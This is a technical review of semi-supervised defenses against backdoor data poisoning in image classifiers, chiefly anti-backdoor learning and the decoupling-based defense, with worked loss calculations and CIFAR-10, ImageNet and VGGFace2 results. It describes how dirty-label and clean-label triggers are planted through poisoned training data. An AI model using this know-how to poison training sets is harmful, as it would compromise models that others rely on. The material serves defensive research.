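# Semi-supervised backdoor defenses that discard the labels of suspicious training images

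## Backdoor poisoning and semi-supervised learning before 2022

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden rule that the model learns during training. When an image contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance. It behaves normally on all other images. An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the model through data poisoning, which means adding altered and mislabeled images to the training set. This is possible because many developers train on images that strangers gathered and labeled, since collecting their own is slow and expensive.

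Some backdoor defenses inspect or repair a finished model, some screen the images that users later feed to it, and others work during training. In the last group, the defender trains on a dataset that may contain poisoned images and tries to end up with a clean model. Some of these defenses sort the training images into a trusted pool, whose labels the defender keeps, and a suspicious pool, whose labels the defender discards. The model then learns from both pools by semi-supervised learning, which combines labeled and unlabeled examples. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) took this approach with the decoupling-based defense (DBD) in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, and Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) followed with the adaptive splitting defense (ASD) in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*. Most of the techniques these defenses combine already existed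 by the end of 2021.

### Planting a backdoor through data alone

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel color photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images. Suppose an attacker can poison 5% of the training set and wants the model to classify images containing the trigger as "bird", the target label. The attacker takes 2,500 images from the other nine classes, adds the trigger to each, changes their labels to "bird", and leaves the remaining 47,500 images unchanged. This is a dirty-label attack because the poisoned images have wrong labels.

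The "bird" class now holds 7,500 images, a third of which are trucks, cats and ships with a trigger added. No image with any other label carries the trigger, so within this dataset the trigger predicts "bird" perfectly. Ordinary training strengthens the features that predict the labels, and a recurring mark is far easier to learn than the general appearance of a bird. The trained model still classifies a truck correctly unless someone adds the trigger, which makes it predict "bird".

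Researchers measure the outcome with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target label. Formally, ASR is the probability that f(G(x)) = t given that y ≠ t, where f is the classifier, G adds the trigger to an image x, y is the image's true class and t is the target label. If the target label on CIFAR-10 is "bird", ASR is the share of the 9,000 non-bird test images that the model classifies as "bird" after the trigger is added. Huang and colleagues, like most researchers, exclude the real birds because a correct answer on a triggered bird would be counted as a successful attack.

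A defender wants high clean accuracy and a low attack success rate, but high clean accuracy does not indicate that the attack success rate is low. When Huang and colleagues trained a standard network with no defense at a 5% poisoning rate, three different dirty-label attacks left clean accuracy between 94% and 95% and succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. A defense need not bring the attack success rate to exactly zero, because even a backdoor-free model misclassifies some images into the target class. If a model with 95% accuracy spreads its mistakes evenly over nine wrong classes, this happens to a little more than half a percent of images from other classes. Differences of a few tenths of a percent between very low attack success rates therefore mean little.

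### What the attacker and the defender can do

Early work gave the attacker more power than this. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who sends a network design to an outside company for training, where the company is the attacker and can alter the data, the training settings or the final weights. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) then showed that an attack can succeed when the attacker knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can only add images. About 50 poisoned images, few enough for one dishonest member of a data collection team to add, gave an attack success rate above 90% on a face recognition dataset of around 600,000 images.

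The defenses assume this weaker attacker, who can edit the training set in any way, while the defender controls the network's architecture, the loss function and the training schedule. The defender does not know which images carry a trigger, how many do, what the trigger looks like, or whether the dataset has been tampered with at all. Huang and colleagues' method also does not need a set of images known to be clean, which many repair methods require.

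The defender's only advantage is therefore the freedom to change how the model is trained. The defender can ignore labels, give some images more weight than others, and train in stages, without deciding whether each image is poisoned. The defense must also work on a clean dataset, because discarding useful data on suspicion can make the model less accurate even when nobody has attacked.

### The attacks that recur in the results

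BadNets uses the simplest trigger, a small solid mark in a fixed place. Gu and colleagues put a yellow sticky note on a stop sign, and Huang and colleagues use a 2-by-2-pixel square on CIFAR-10. Blended, from Chen and colleagues, instead lays a second picture over the whole image, so faintly that a viewer may miss it. On CIFAR-10, the second picture is usually a Hello Kitty cartoon at 10% opacity.

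*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight, smooth warping of the image as its trigger instead of adding anything to the picture. Networks are good at detecting such distortions, which people tend to miss. In a human inspection test, participants misjudged 28% of the images in the WaNet trial, compared with under 8% in the trials of four older kinds of trigger.

The input-aware attack (IAB) uses a visible pattern that differs from image to image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, designed the patterns so that one made for a given image has no effect on another. Their backdoored CIFAR-10 model still classified about 88% of images correctly when they carried a pattern meant for a different image. The sample-specific attack (SSBA) also varies its trigger, using invisible noise that encodes a short string of text. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible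 Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, argued that existing defenses worked mainly because every poisoned image shared one trigger, which a defender could reconstruct and remove.

Refool's trigger imitates a reflection in window glass, which many ordinary photographs contain. *Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as a clean-label attack, which alters only images already in the target class, so every label is correct. Gao and colleagues, however, run it at the same 5% poisoning rate as the dirty-label attacks.

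The label-consistent attack is the standard clean-label test. It adds a small pattern like the BadNets trigger, sometimes repeated in all four corners, to images that do show the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, found that adding a BadNets trigger to correctly labeled images hardly works. The network can already recognize a bird, for example, from its shape, so it relies little on the trigger. They therefore distorted the images slightly beforehand, making them harder for a network to classify but still plausible to a person. Huang and colleagues poison a quarter of the target class this way, or 1,250 images (2.5% of CIFAR-10).

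Two of these attacks are tested under harder conditions in the defense papers than in their own. For both WaNet and the input-aware attack, Nguyen and Tran assumed that the attacker controls training, and they used that control to make the backdoor respond only to the intended trigger. Researchers who test training-time defenses use the triggers to poison a dataset, then leave training to the defender. A good score "against WaNet" therefore measures performance against WaNet's trigger when used by a weaker attacker than Nguyen and Tran assumed.

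### Anti-backdoor learning: poisoned images are easy to learn

A defender needs a measurable difference between poisoned and clean images to separate them. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) found one in the training loss, which measures how badly the model's prediction for an image fits the given label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that label. It is about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. Training lowers the loss faster for some images than for others.

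Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, trained a network normally on each poisoned version, and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean images separately. The loss on poisoned images fell much faster for all nine attacks. For six of them, it was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the data), while the loss on clean images was still high. The drop was steeper for stronger attacks. They argue that attackers cannot easily avoid this, because a trigger that the network learns slowly produces either a weak backdoor or one that needs many more poisoned images. Two attacks that work through the network's internal features slowed the drop somewhat but did not eliminate it.

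Li and colleagues explain why it is not enough to delete the images with the lowest loss after a few epochs and then continue training. Loss falls quickly on poisoned images on average, but more slowly on some of them. At a 10% poisoning rate there are 5,000 poisoned images, so a filter that catches 98% still leaves 100, and for some attacks 50 or 100 are enough. Waiting longer does not help, because after about 20 epochs many clean images have low loss too. By the time the poisoned images can be identified by their low loss, the model has also already learned the backdoor.

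Their method, anti-backdoor learning (ABL), deals with these problems in two stages. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, it replaces the loss ℓ on each image with sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, where γ is a threshold set at 0.5. Training lowers the loss as usual while it is above 0.5, but raises it once it falls below 0.5, because the sign flips. The loss on clean images stays near the threshold, where the model gives the correct class a probability of about 0.6. The loss on poisoned images falls so fast that many still end up below the threshold. At the end of this stage, the defender isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10.

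In the second stage, the model is trained to minimize its average loss on the other 99% of the images minus its average loss on the isolated 1%. Subtracting the loss on the isolated images makes the model unlearn the backdoor, because it gets worse at predicting the target label from the trigger. At a 10% poisoning rate, at least 4,500 poisoned images remain in the larger group with their labels, and the model continues to learn the backdoor from them. According to Li and colleagues, unlearning can still work because all the poisoned images depend on the same link between trigger and target label, so breaking it on a few hundred of them breaks it on the rest.

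Against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, with clean accuracy of 84.8%. The same small network reached 89.1% when trained on clean data without a defense. Results varied considerably, as four of the attacks show at two poisoning rates. "Trojan" is an attack with a patch-like trigger, and the input-aware attack is called "Dynamic" in the paper.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ASR after ABL, 10% poisoned | ASR after ABL, 50% poisoned |
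|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Trojan | 3.8% | 16.1% |
| Blended | 16.2% | 27.3% |
| Input-aware | 18.5% | 25.7% |

The defense was also weakest against Blended on German traffic signs, where the model still assigned the target label to a quarter of triggered images. Li and colleagues suspect that a faint overlay is harder to isolate and unlearn because it resembles things that occur naturally in clean photographs. Isolating more images reduces the attack success rate further, but it also makes the model unlearn more clean images, which lowers accuracy.

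"Anti-Backdoor Learning" (ABL) also tested milder remedies after isolating 20% of the data under a BadNets attack. Retraining from scratch on the remaining 80% left an attack success rate of 11.2%, presumably because some poisoned images remained in that portion. Shuffling the labels of the isolated images left a rate of 30.2%, compared with 3.0% for full ABL.

ABL also wastes useful images in a dirty-label attack. A triggered truck labeled "bird" is still a good picture of a truck, but reverse training uses it only as an example of what to unlearn. Gao and colleagues later objected that this discards useful features and lowers accuracy, and that ABL makes its selection once and never revises it. A defender could avoid the first problem by removing the false label and keeping the picture, and research on noisy labels had already worked out how to do that.

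### Noisy labels, and a signal that points the other way

Labels can be wrong even without an attacker. Search engines return irrelevant pictures, shops tag their products carelessly, and tired annotators make mistakes. A large network trained on such data will eventually memorize the errors, which makes it less accurate on new images. But networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize exceptions, so in the early epochs a correctly labeled image usually has low loss and a mislabeled one has high loss.

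*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) built a full training method on this. After ten warm-up epochs on CIFAR-10, the method fits two overlapping bell curves (a two-component Gaussian mixture) to the losses of all the training images, one for the low losses and one for the high. This gives each image a probability w of belonging to the low-loss group. Images with w of at least 0.5 keep their labels, and the rest become unlabeled data. The method repeats the split at every epoch, so later epochs can correct early mistakes.

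A model that sorts its own training data can reinforce its own errors, because an image that wrongly enters the labeled set soon acquires a low loss and stays there. DivideMix therefore trains two networks at the same time, and each one sorts the data for the other. It also replaces each label it keeps with a weighted average of the given label (weight w) and the network's own prediction (weight 1 − w).

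With random labels on 80% of CIFAR-10, ordinary training ended at 26.1% accuracy and DivideMix at 92.9%. Li and colleagues also tested a simpler version, in which a single network splits the data by its own losses and then applies MixMatch, an existing semi-supervised algorithm, without refinements. That version reached 89.1%, so most of the improvement came from splitting the data by loss and discarding the doubtful labels, an approach the backdoor defenses later adopted.

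Backdoor defenses could not use DivideMix unchanged, because it treats high loss as the mark of a wrong label, whereas ABL treats *low* loss as the mark of a poisoned image. Both findings hold, but for different kinds of error. If 2,500 random pictures in CIFAR-10 are falsely labeled "bird," a network can fit them only by memorizing them one at a time. If those pictures all carry the trigger, the network can fit them with a single shortcut, and an unmodified DivideMix would tend to classify them as clean. DivideMix already had some difficulty with milder patterns in the wrong labels, such as deer labeled as horses. The network fitted these so quickly during warm-up that the two bell curves DivideMix fits to the losses overlapped, and it needed an added penalty on overconfident predictions.

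Whether a triggered truck labeled "bird" looks easy or hard thus depends on which model computes the loss. Turner and colleagues had already tested this with a classifier trained on 1,024 clean images, which contained no triggers. They used it to compute losses on a CIFAR-10 training set with 100 BadNets images among the 50,000. The classifier treated the poisoned images as ordinary mislabeled ones, and their losses tended to be high. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Removing those 300 would still have left about 80 poisoned images, so the filter was far from sufficient. The result does show that the noisy-label approach can apply to backdoors, provided that the model used to rank the images has not learned the trigger. Huang and colleagues would try to obtain such a model by learning image features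 without labels, using SimCLR, and then ranking images by symmetric cross-entropy, a loss designed for noisy labels.

### MixMatch, step by step

After the split, a semi-supervised algorithm trains the model on both pools. *MixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) introduced the algorithm that DivideMix adapted and that DBD and ASD use by default. It computes a single loss from a batch of labeled images and an equally large batch of unlabeled ones.

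MixMatch first guesses labels for the unlabeled images. It makes two randomly altered copies of each image (flipped or cropped slightly differently), computes the current model's class probabilities for both, and averages them. For example, if a model with three classes gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for one copy and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for the other, the average is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). MixMatch then trains the model toward this average on both copies, which pushes it to give the same answer however the image is flipped or cropped.

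The next step sharpens the average, so that the model trains toward a more confident answer than it gave. It raises each probability p to the power 1/T, then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to one. T is called the "temperature". Berthelot and colleagues set it to 0.5 in all their experiments, which means that each probability is squared before the division. In the example, the squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing them by their sum, 0.46, gives a guessed label of roughly (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). The guessed label still spreads probability over all the classes, and would put all of it on class one only as T approaches zero.

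MixMatch then applies a technique called MixUp, which pairs every image, labeled or not, with a random partner from the two batches combined. It blends the two images pixel by pixel and their labels in the same proportion. The first image's weight, λ, is random, but the algorithm replaces it with 1 − λ whenever that is larger. Each blend therefore stays closer to its first image and counts as labeled or unlabeled accordingly. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the unlabeled image is paired with a labeled image of class two, whose label is (0, 1, 0). The blend is 80% the unlabeled image and 20% the labeled one, and its target is about (0.626, 0.357, 0.017). Training on such blends discourages the model from memorizing individual images.

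Finally, the algorithm computes two loss terms and adds them:

total loss = cross-entropy on the labeled blends + λ_U × squared error on the unlabeled blends

The squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the target and the model's prediction, divided by the number of classes. If the model predicts (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for the blend above, the squared error is about 0.008. A labeled image whose correct class receives a probability of 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 0.69, so without some correction the unlabeled images would have little effect on training. The weight λ_U is therefore large. On CIFAR-10 it is 75, which raises 0.008 to about 0.6. The weight rises gradually to its full value over the first 16,000 training steps, when the model's predictions are still poor.

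Berthelot and colleagues chose squared error, which is bounded, for the unlabeled term because some guesses will be wrong. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the model's probability for the guessed class approaches zero, so one confidently wrong guess could dominate a batch.

On CIFAR-10, semi-supervised learning lost little accuracy when most of the labels were removed. The network that Berthelot and colleagues used had an error rate of 4.17% with all 50,000 labels. Their semi-supervised method, MixMatch, had an error rate of 6.24% with 4,000 labels and the other images unlabeled. With 250 labels, 25 per class, its error rate was 11.08%, compared with 36.03% for the next best method. A defense that discards half the training labels still has 25,000, so these figures suggest that it could discard many correct labels along with the poisoned ones without losing much accuracy.

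Those experiments were easier than training on a poisoned dataset would be. The remaining labels were correct and came from a random sample of the images, whereas a defender who keeps the labels of the images with the lowest loss keeps those of the easy images and of any poisoned images that also have low loss. The unlabeled images in Berthelot and colleagues' tests also carried no triggers. MixMatch guesses labels using the model being trained. If that model has begun to respond to the trigger, it will guess "bird" for a triggered truck and restore the label that the defender removed.

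## 2022: how the decoupling-based defense works

DBD is designed to start semi-supervised learning from a model that has not learned the trigger. Huang and colleagues presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022 and named it for the way it divides up training. In an image classifier, a feature extractor turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a final layer turns the features into class probabilities. In ResNet-18, which Huang and colleagues use on CIFAR-10, the extractor has about 11 million adjustable weights and the final layer about 5,000. Ordinary supervised training adjusts all of them together to fit the labels. DBD first trains the extractor without labels, then the final layer alone with all the labels, and finally the whole network with only the labels that look trustworthy.

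### Where poisoned images lie in feature space

The defense is based on an observation about the features of poisoned images. Huang and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with BadNets and, separately, with the label-consistent attack. They trained two networks on each poisoned dataset, one in the ordinary way for 200 epochs and the other for 1,000 epochs with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that ignores the labels. They took the features of poisoned and clean images from the output of each network's feature extractor and plotted them with t-SNE, which places images with similar features close together on a two-dimensional map.

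After ordinary training, the poisoned images formed a separate cluster under both attacks. In a dirty-label attack, a triggered truck and a triggered cat share little except the trigger and the false label, so the extractor must have been responding mainly to the trigger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to training both parts of the network together. The extractor has enough capacity to detect the trigger, and training on the shared label pushes it to give all triggered images similar features. After SimCLR training, the separate cluster was gone, and triggered trucks lay among the other trucks.

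A t-SNE map is weak evidence on its own, because it distorts distances and the reader has to judge it by eye. Huang and colleagues also give two explanations of the label-consistent result that are hard to reconcile. They write in one place that the poisoned images lie near clean images of their true class, and in another that these images scatter because the attacker's distortions make them resemble other classes to a network. This difficulty does not arise for dirty-label attacks, and the sorting in DBD's second stage is a stronger test of the observation.

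### The three stages

| Stage | Part trained | Labels used | Loss | Epochs on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feature extractor | None | SimCLR's contrastive loss | 100 |
| 2 | Final layer | All | Symmetric cross-entropy | 10 |
| 3 | Whole network | Those of the trusted pool | MixMatch | 190 |

In the first stage, SimCLR trains the extractor to match up altered copies of the same image. It makes two copies of each of the 512 images in a batch, and randomly crops, resizes, flips, recolors and blurs each copy. Every copy i then has one partner j among the other 1,023 copies. The loss for the pair is

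loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) ÷ Σ exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ]

where z_i stands for the features of copy i, and the sum runs over every copy k except i itself. The similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between two lists of features: 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose that τ is 0.5, and that a copy has a similarity of 0.9 with its partner and of 0.1 and 0 with two other copies. The three exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 1, so the partner's share of the total is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Training lowers the loss by pulling partners together and pushing all other copies apart.

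To match two altered copies of the same image, the extractor has to rely on features that survive cropping and recoloring, such as the outline of a truck. Images of the same class therefore tend to get similar features, even though the method never uses class labels. The trigger does not dominate the learned features as it does in ordinary training, according to Huang and colleagues, because the random alterations damage it and no label connects one triggered image with another.

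Cropping can remove a 2-by-2-pixel square trigger, but part of a Blended overlay remains in every crop. Detecting that overlay also helps the extractor slightly when it matches two copies of the same image. At a 5% poisoning rate, about 26 images in a batch of 512 carry the trigger, so detecting it in one copy rules out most of the wrong candidates for the other, though it cannot identify the right one. Training without labels therefore removes the main benefit of learning the trigger, but some trace of it may still reach the features.

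Huang and colleagues run SimCLR for 100 epochs in the defense, rather than the 1,000 they used to make their maps. They care more about keeping the trigger out of the extractor than about making the extractor excellent, and they found 100 epochs sufficient. DBD performed about equally well when they replaced SimCLR with MoCo-V2 or BYOL, two other self-supervised methods.

In the second stage, the defender freezes the extractor and trains the final layer on all 50,000 images with their given labels, including the false ones. The loss is symmetric cross-entropy (SCE), which adds a second term to ordinary cross-entropy. After ten epochs, the defender computes this loss for every image. The 25,000 images with the lowest loss become the trusted pool, and the defender discards the labels of the other 25,000.

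A random split would leave about 1,250 of the 2,500 poisoned images in the trusted pool. DBD's split left 8 under BadNets, 6 under Blended and 38 under WaNet. These counts support the observation about feature space better than the maps do, because the sorting would be unlikely to work if the frozen features grouped triggered images together. The 38 WaNet images might still do harm, since Li and colleagues found that 50 poisoned images were enough for some attacks.

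The frozen extractor with its new final layer already resists the backdoor fairly well, so a defender could stop here. Huang and colleagues continue because the extractor has never adapted to the ten classes, which lowers accuracy, and because the false labels interfere with training the final layer.

In the third stage, the defender unfreezes the whole model and trains it on both pools with MixMatch. The temperature for sharpening guessed labels is 0.5, as in Berthelot and colleagues' experiments, but the weight on the unlabeled images is 15, a fifth of what they used on CIFAR-10, so the guessed labels count for less relative to the trusted ones. After every epoch, the defender recomputes the SCE loss of all 50,000 images with the current model and selects a new trusted half, so a clean image that looked suspicious at first can regain its label.

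Re-sorting also carries a risk, because once the extractor can change, it can learn the trigger from any poisoned images left in the trusted pool. The loss on other poisoned images then falls, and the next sort admits more of them. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, trace some of these relapses to poisoned images that already belonged to the target class. They choose images for poisoning at random from all ten classes, so about a tenth of them already have the target label. If the target class is "bird", a bird image with the trigger has a correct label and a low loss, so DBD tends to keep it in the trusted pool, and the model can relearn the backdoor from a few such images.

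The procedure is slow. Huang and colleagues estimate that SimCLR takes about four times as long as ordinary supervised training, the second stage about 60% as long, and MixMatch about twice as long. If those ratios hold per epoch, the 300 epochs of DBD take as long as roughly 790 ordinary ones, nearly four times the 200 epochs that the undefended network received. Zhao and Wressnegger ran SimCLR for the full 1,000 epochs and needed 19 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with about half an hour for training without a defense. With the released code, SCLBD's *DBD*, the defender runs only two programs, one for SimCLR and one for the fine-tuning.

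### Why poisoned images have a high loss here

Anti-backdoor learning treats the images with the lowest loss as poisoned, whereas DBD removes the labels of those with the highest. A normally trained network learns the trigger, so its loss on a triggered truck labeled "bird" is close to zero. Zhao and Wressnegger's own defense, HARVEY, also looks for poisoned images among those with low loss.

In DBD's frozen features, the same truck looks almost like any other truck. The final layer only computes a weighted sum of these features, so if none of them responds to the trigger, the layer cannot treat triggered trucks differently. It gives the image a high probability of being a truck and a low probability of being a bird. Because the image is labeled "bird", the loss is high.

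The size of the effect can be estimated from an idealized case in which the features reveal only an image's true class. At a 5% poisoning rate, the 2,500 poisoned images include about 278 from each of the nine other classes. The final layer cannot distinguish between the 5,000 trucks, although about 278 of them are labeled "bird". Average cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the shares of each label, so the layer assigns every truck a probability of 94.4% for "truck" and 5.6% for "bird". The loss is about 0.06 for a correctly labeled truck and 2.9 for a triggered one.

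Real features mix up some classes, which raises the loss on clean images, and they may retain a trace of the trigger, which lowers the loss on poisoned ones. The gap between the two losses also shrinks as the attacker poisons more of the data. When 20% of the training images are poisoned, about 22% of the truck images have the label "bird", and the loss on a triggered truck falls to 1.5 even in the ideal case.

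### Symmetric cross-entropy and its reverse term

Huang and colleagues chose symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) to widen the gap between the losses of poisoned and clean images. In a test with BadNets at a 20% poisoning rate, they trained the final layer once with cross-entropy and once with SCE, and the gap was much larger with SCE. Wang, Ma and colleagues introduced this loss in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) to help networks learn difficult classes properly without memorizing wrong labels.

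Let p_k be the probability that the model gives to class k, and let q_k be the label written in the same form, with 1 for the stated class and 0 for every other. Cross-entropy is −Σ q_k log p_k. Only the stated class contributes, so the sum reduces to −log p, where p is the probability of the stated label. The reverse term swaps the two:

reverse term = −Σ p_k log q_k

The stated class now contributes nothing, because log 1 is zero. All the others involve log 0, which is infinite, so implementations replace the zero with a tiny number ε. Each of the other classes then contributes its probability times a constant C = −log ε. Since their probabilities add up to 1 − p, the reverse term equals C(1 − p). Wang and colleagues derived this formula, and Zhao and Wressnegger later used it to analyze how backdoor defenses sort their data. With the weights that Huang and colleagues use, 0.1 and 1, the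 full loss is

SCE = 0.1 × (−log p) + C(1 − p)

The value of C depends on the implementation. Wang and colleagues set it to 4 or 6 in their CIFAR-10 experiments. *Sce Loss* (Packy, 2020) adapts the loss for another task and replaces zeros in the label with 10⁻⁴, which makes C about 9.21. Zhao and Wressnegger print ε = 10⁻⁵, which would give C = 11.51 and C/2 of about 5.76. But they give C/2 as 4.6052, which is half of 9.21, so they probably meant ε = 10⁻⁴.

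The table applies the formula, with C = 9.21, to a typical clean image, a clean image that is hard for the model to classify, and a poisoned image. The last two columns show how strongly each loss pushes the model to raise its score for the stated label. This push is 1 − p for cross-entropy and 0.1(1 − p) + C·p(1 − p) for SCE.

| Image | p | Cross-entropy | SCE | Push from cross-entropy | Push from SCE |
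|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Hard clean | 0.2 | 1.61 | 7.53 | 0.80 | 1.55 |
| Poisoned | 0.05 | 3.00 | 9.05 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

The reverse term makes up almost all of the SCE loss (8.75 of the 9.05 for the poisoned image). But SCE and cross-entropy both fall steadily as p rises, so for any one model they rank all the images in the same order and produce the same trusted half. The value of C does not change this order.

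SCE helps because it also trains the final layer, and so changes the probabilities themselves. Cross-entropy pushes hardest on the poisoned image, where the model disagrees most with the label, while SCE pushes least on it. The push from the reverse term is strongest at p = 0.5 and falls toward zero as p does. Wang and colleagues justify this by arguing that a label to which the network gives almost no probability is probably wrong. In the idealized case of the 5,000 trucks, a final layer trained with SCE would give "bird" a probability of less than 0.1%, compared with 5.6% for cross-entropy. With a fifth of the data poisoned, the figures would be 0.4% and 22%.

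Wang and colleagues also prove that the reverse term, used alone, can tolerate mislabeling that depends only on an image's class. The proof requires that correct labels outnumber each kind of wrong label within each class and that some classifier fit the clean data perfectly. In ordinary training, a backdoor attack falls outside the theorem because its false labels depend on the trigger as well as the class. If the frozen features hide the trigger, however, the final layer can learn only that a few percent of each class have the target label, and the theorem covers that kind of noise. Real features still do not allow a perfect classifier, so the theorem supports the method but does not guarantee that it works.

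Zhao and Wressnegger argue that the cross-entropy part of SCE does more harm than good in DBD. In their tests, the losses of poisoned and clean images overlapped heavily under cross-entropy, much less under SCE, and least under the reverse term alone. The reverse term also ranges from 0 to C, so C/2, where p is 0.5, is a natural cutoff. DBD does not require SCE, since Huang and colleagues obtained similar results with two other losses designed for noisy labels.

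### Correct labels that look wrong

The hard clean image has an SCE loss of 7.5, much closer to the poisoned image's 9.05 than to the typical clean image's 0.93. A cutoff at C/2 on the reverse term would discard its label too. The loss measures only how far a label is from the model's prediction, which can be wrong. Zhao and Wressnegger found this overlap between poisoned and hard clean images in DBD even when they sorted by the reverse term alone.

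Huang and colleagues' own results also show the overlap. They ranked only the images with the target label by loss and counted how many at the top were poisoned. Under BadNets, the top 375 were all poisoned, but about 30% of the top 2,250 were clean, even though more than 900 poisoned images ranked below them. Under Blended, a quarter of the top 2,250 were clean, while under WaNet almost all were poisoned. The trusted pool under BadNets nevertheless contained only 8 poisoned images, so it was this clean largely because DBD discards so many labels.

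Huang and colleagues accept this drawback. They write that they aim to keep the trusted pool as free of poison as possible, not to separate poisoned from clean images accurately. The defender can keep more than half of the labels, but a larger trusted pool is more likely to contain poisoned images. When the defender keeps the usual half and 5% of the data is poisoned, the suspicious pool contains at least 22,500 clean images, or at least nine for every poisoned one.

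Discarding the label does little harm for many of those images, because the model can guess it correctly, but it does more harm for images that are hard to classify. Suppose the model gives a photograph of a bird against the sky a probability of 0.2 for "bird" and 0.6 for "airplane", with the rest spread evenly over the other classes. If DBD discards the label and the model makes the same prediction in the third stage, MixMatch sharpens it to about 0.1 for "bird" and 0.89 for "airplane". DBD then trains the model toward "airplane", even though the discarded label was correct.

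## 2022: what the first experiments showed

Huang and colleagues tested DBD on all of CIFAR-10 and on subsets of two larger collections, ImageNet (everyday photographs) and VGGFace2 (faces). Both subsets had 30 classes and images of 224 by 224 pixels, with 38,939 training images from ImageNet and 9,051 from VGGFace2. They used two standard networks, ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and DenseNet-121 for VGGFace2. In the dirty-label tests, the attacker poisoned 5% of the training set, and the target was always label 3 ("cat" on CIFAR-10).

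In the 30-class ImageNet subset, a 5% poisoning rate means that most images with the target label are poisoned. An average class has about 1,300 images, and the attacker adds about 1,950 poisoned ones to the target class. This doesn't necessarily make DBD's sorting harder, because the sorting depends mainly on the share of each true class's images that carry the false label, which is still about 5%.

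The attacks also needed some adjustment for larger images. BadNets used a 32-by-32-pixel Apple logo, and Blended used random noise instead of Hello Kitty. On ImageNet, WaNet succeeded only 7% of the time with its usual 4-by-4 grid of control points. Huang and colleagues refined the grid to 224 by 224, one control point per pixel, which raised the success rate to 96%. The resulting trigger is no longer the smooth distortion that Nguyen and Tran designed, so the ImageNet results for "WaNet" concern a rather different attack.

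### Results on three datasets

The two strongest competing defenses repair a model after training. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a pattern that could serve as the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean images, then uses the copy to correct the original. Unlike DBD, both need images known to be clean, and Huang and colleagues gave them 5% of the clean training data. Each cell in the table shows clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent.

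| Dataset and attack | No defense | Neural Cleanse | NAD | DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 94.9 / 100 | 94.3 / 2.3 | 90.5 / 1.2 | 92.4 / 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 94.1 / 98.3 | 93.0 / 5.7 | 89.7 / 1.5 | 92.2 / 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 94.3 / 98.6 | 92.4 / 98.5 | 91.8 / 9.5 | 91.2 / 0.4 |
| ImageNet, BadNets | 80.2 / 90.5 | 80.7 / 32.2 | 73.5 / 5.8 | 81.0 / 0.3 |
| ImageNet, Blended | 82.1 / 95.6 | 82.1 / 27.3 | 70.9 / 8.2 | 81.6 / 0.2 |
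| ImageNet, WaNet | 81.0 / 96.2 | 80.3 / 99.3 | 75.3 / 31.4 | 82.1 / 0.3 |
| VGGFace2, BadNets | 91.5 / 88.1 | 92.2 / 18.8 | 87.3 / 9.5 | 89.7 / 0.2 |
| VGGFace2, Blended | 93.4 / 98.9 | 93.4 / 86.8 | 85.3 / 10.3 | 93.3 / 0.1 |
| VGGFace2, WaNet | 91.4 / 98.8 | 91.3 / 95.1 | 80.7 / 4.4 | 89.3 / 0 |

DBD kept the attack success rate below 2% in all nine cases. Neural Cleanse usually preserved more accuracy but did nothing against WaNet, presumably because it cannot reconstruct a warp. NAD reduced the success rate of every attack but lowered accuracy by up to 11 points.

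Two other competing defenses needed no clean images and did worse. DPSGD, which adds random noise to the training updates, left CIFAR-10 models with about 50% accuracy and attack success rates between 15% and 40%. ShrinkPad, which slightly shrinks each image before the model classifies it, reduced the success rates of the Blended and WaNet attacks to about 4% on ImageNet, but accuracy was only 64%.

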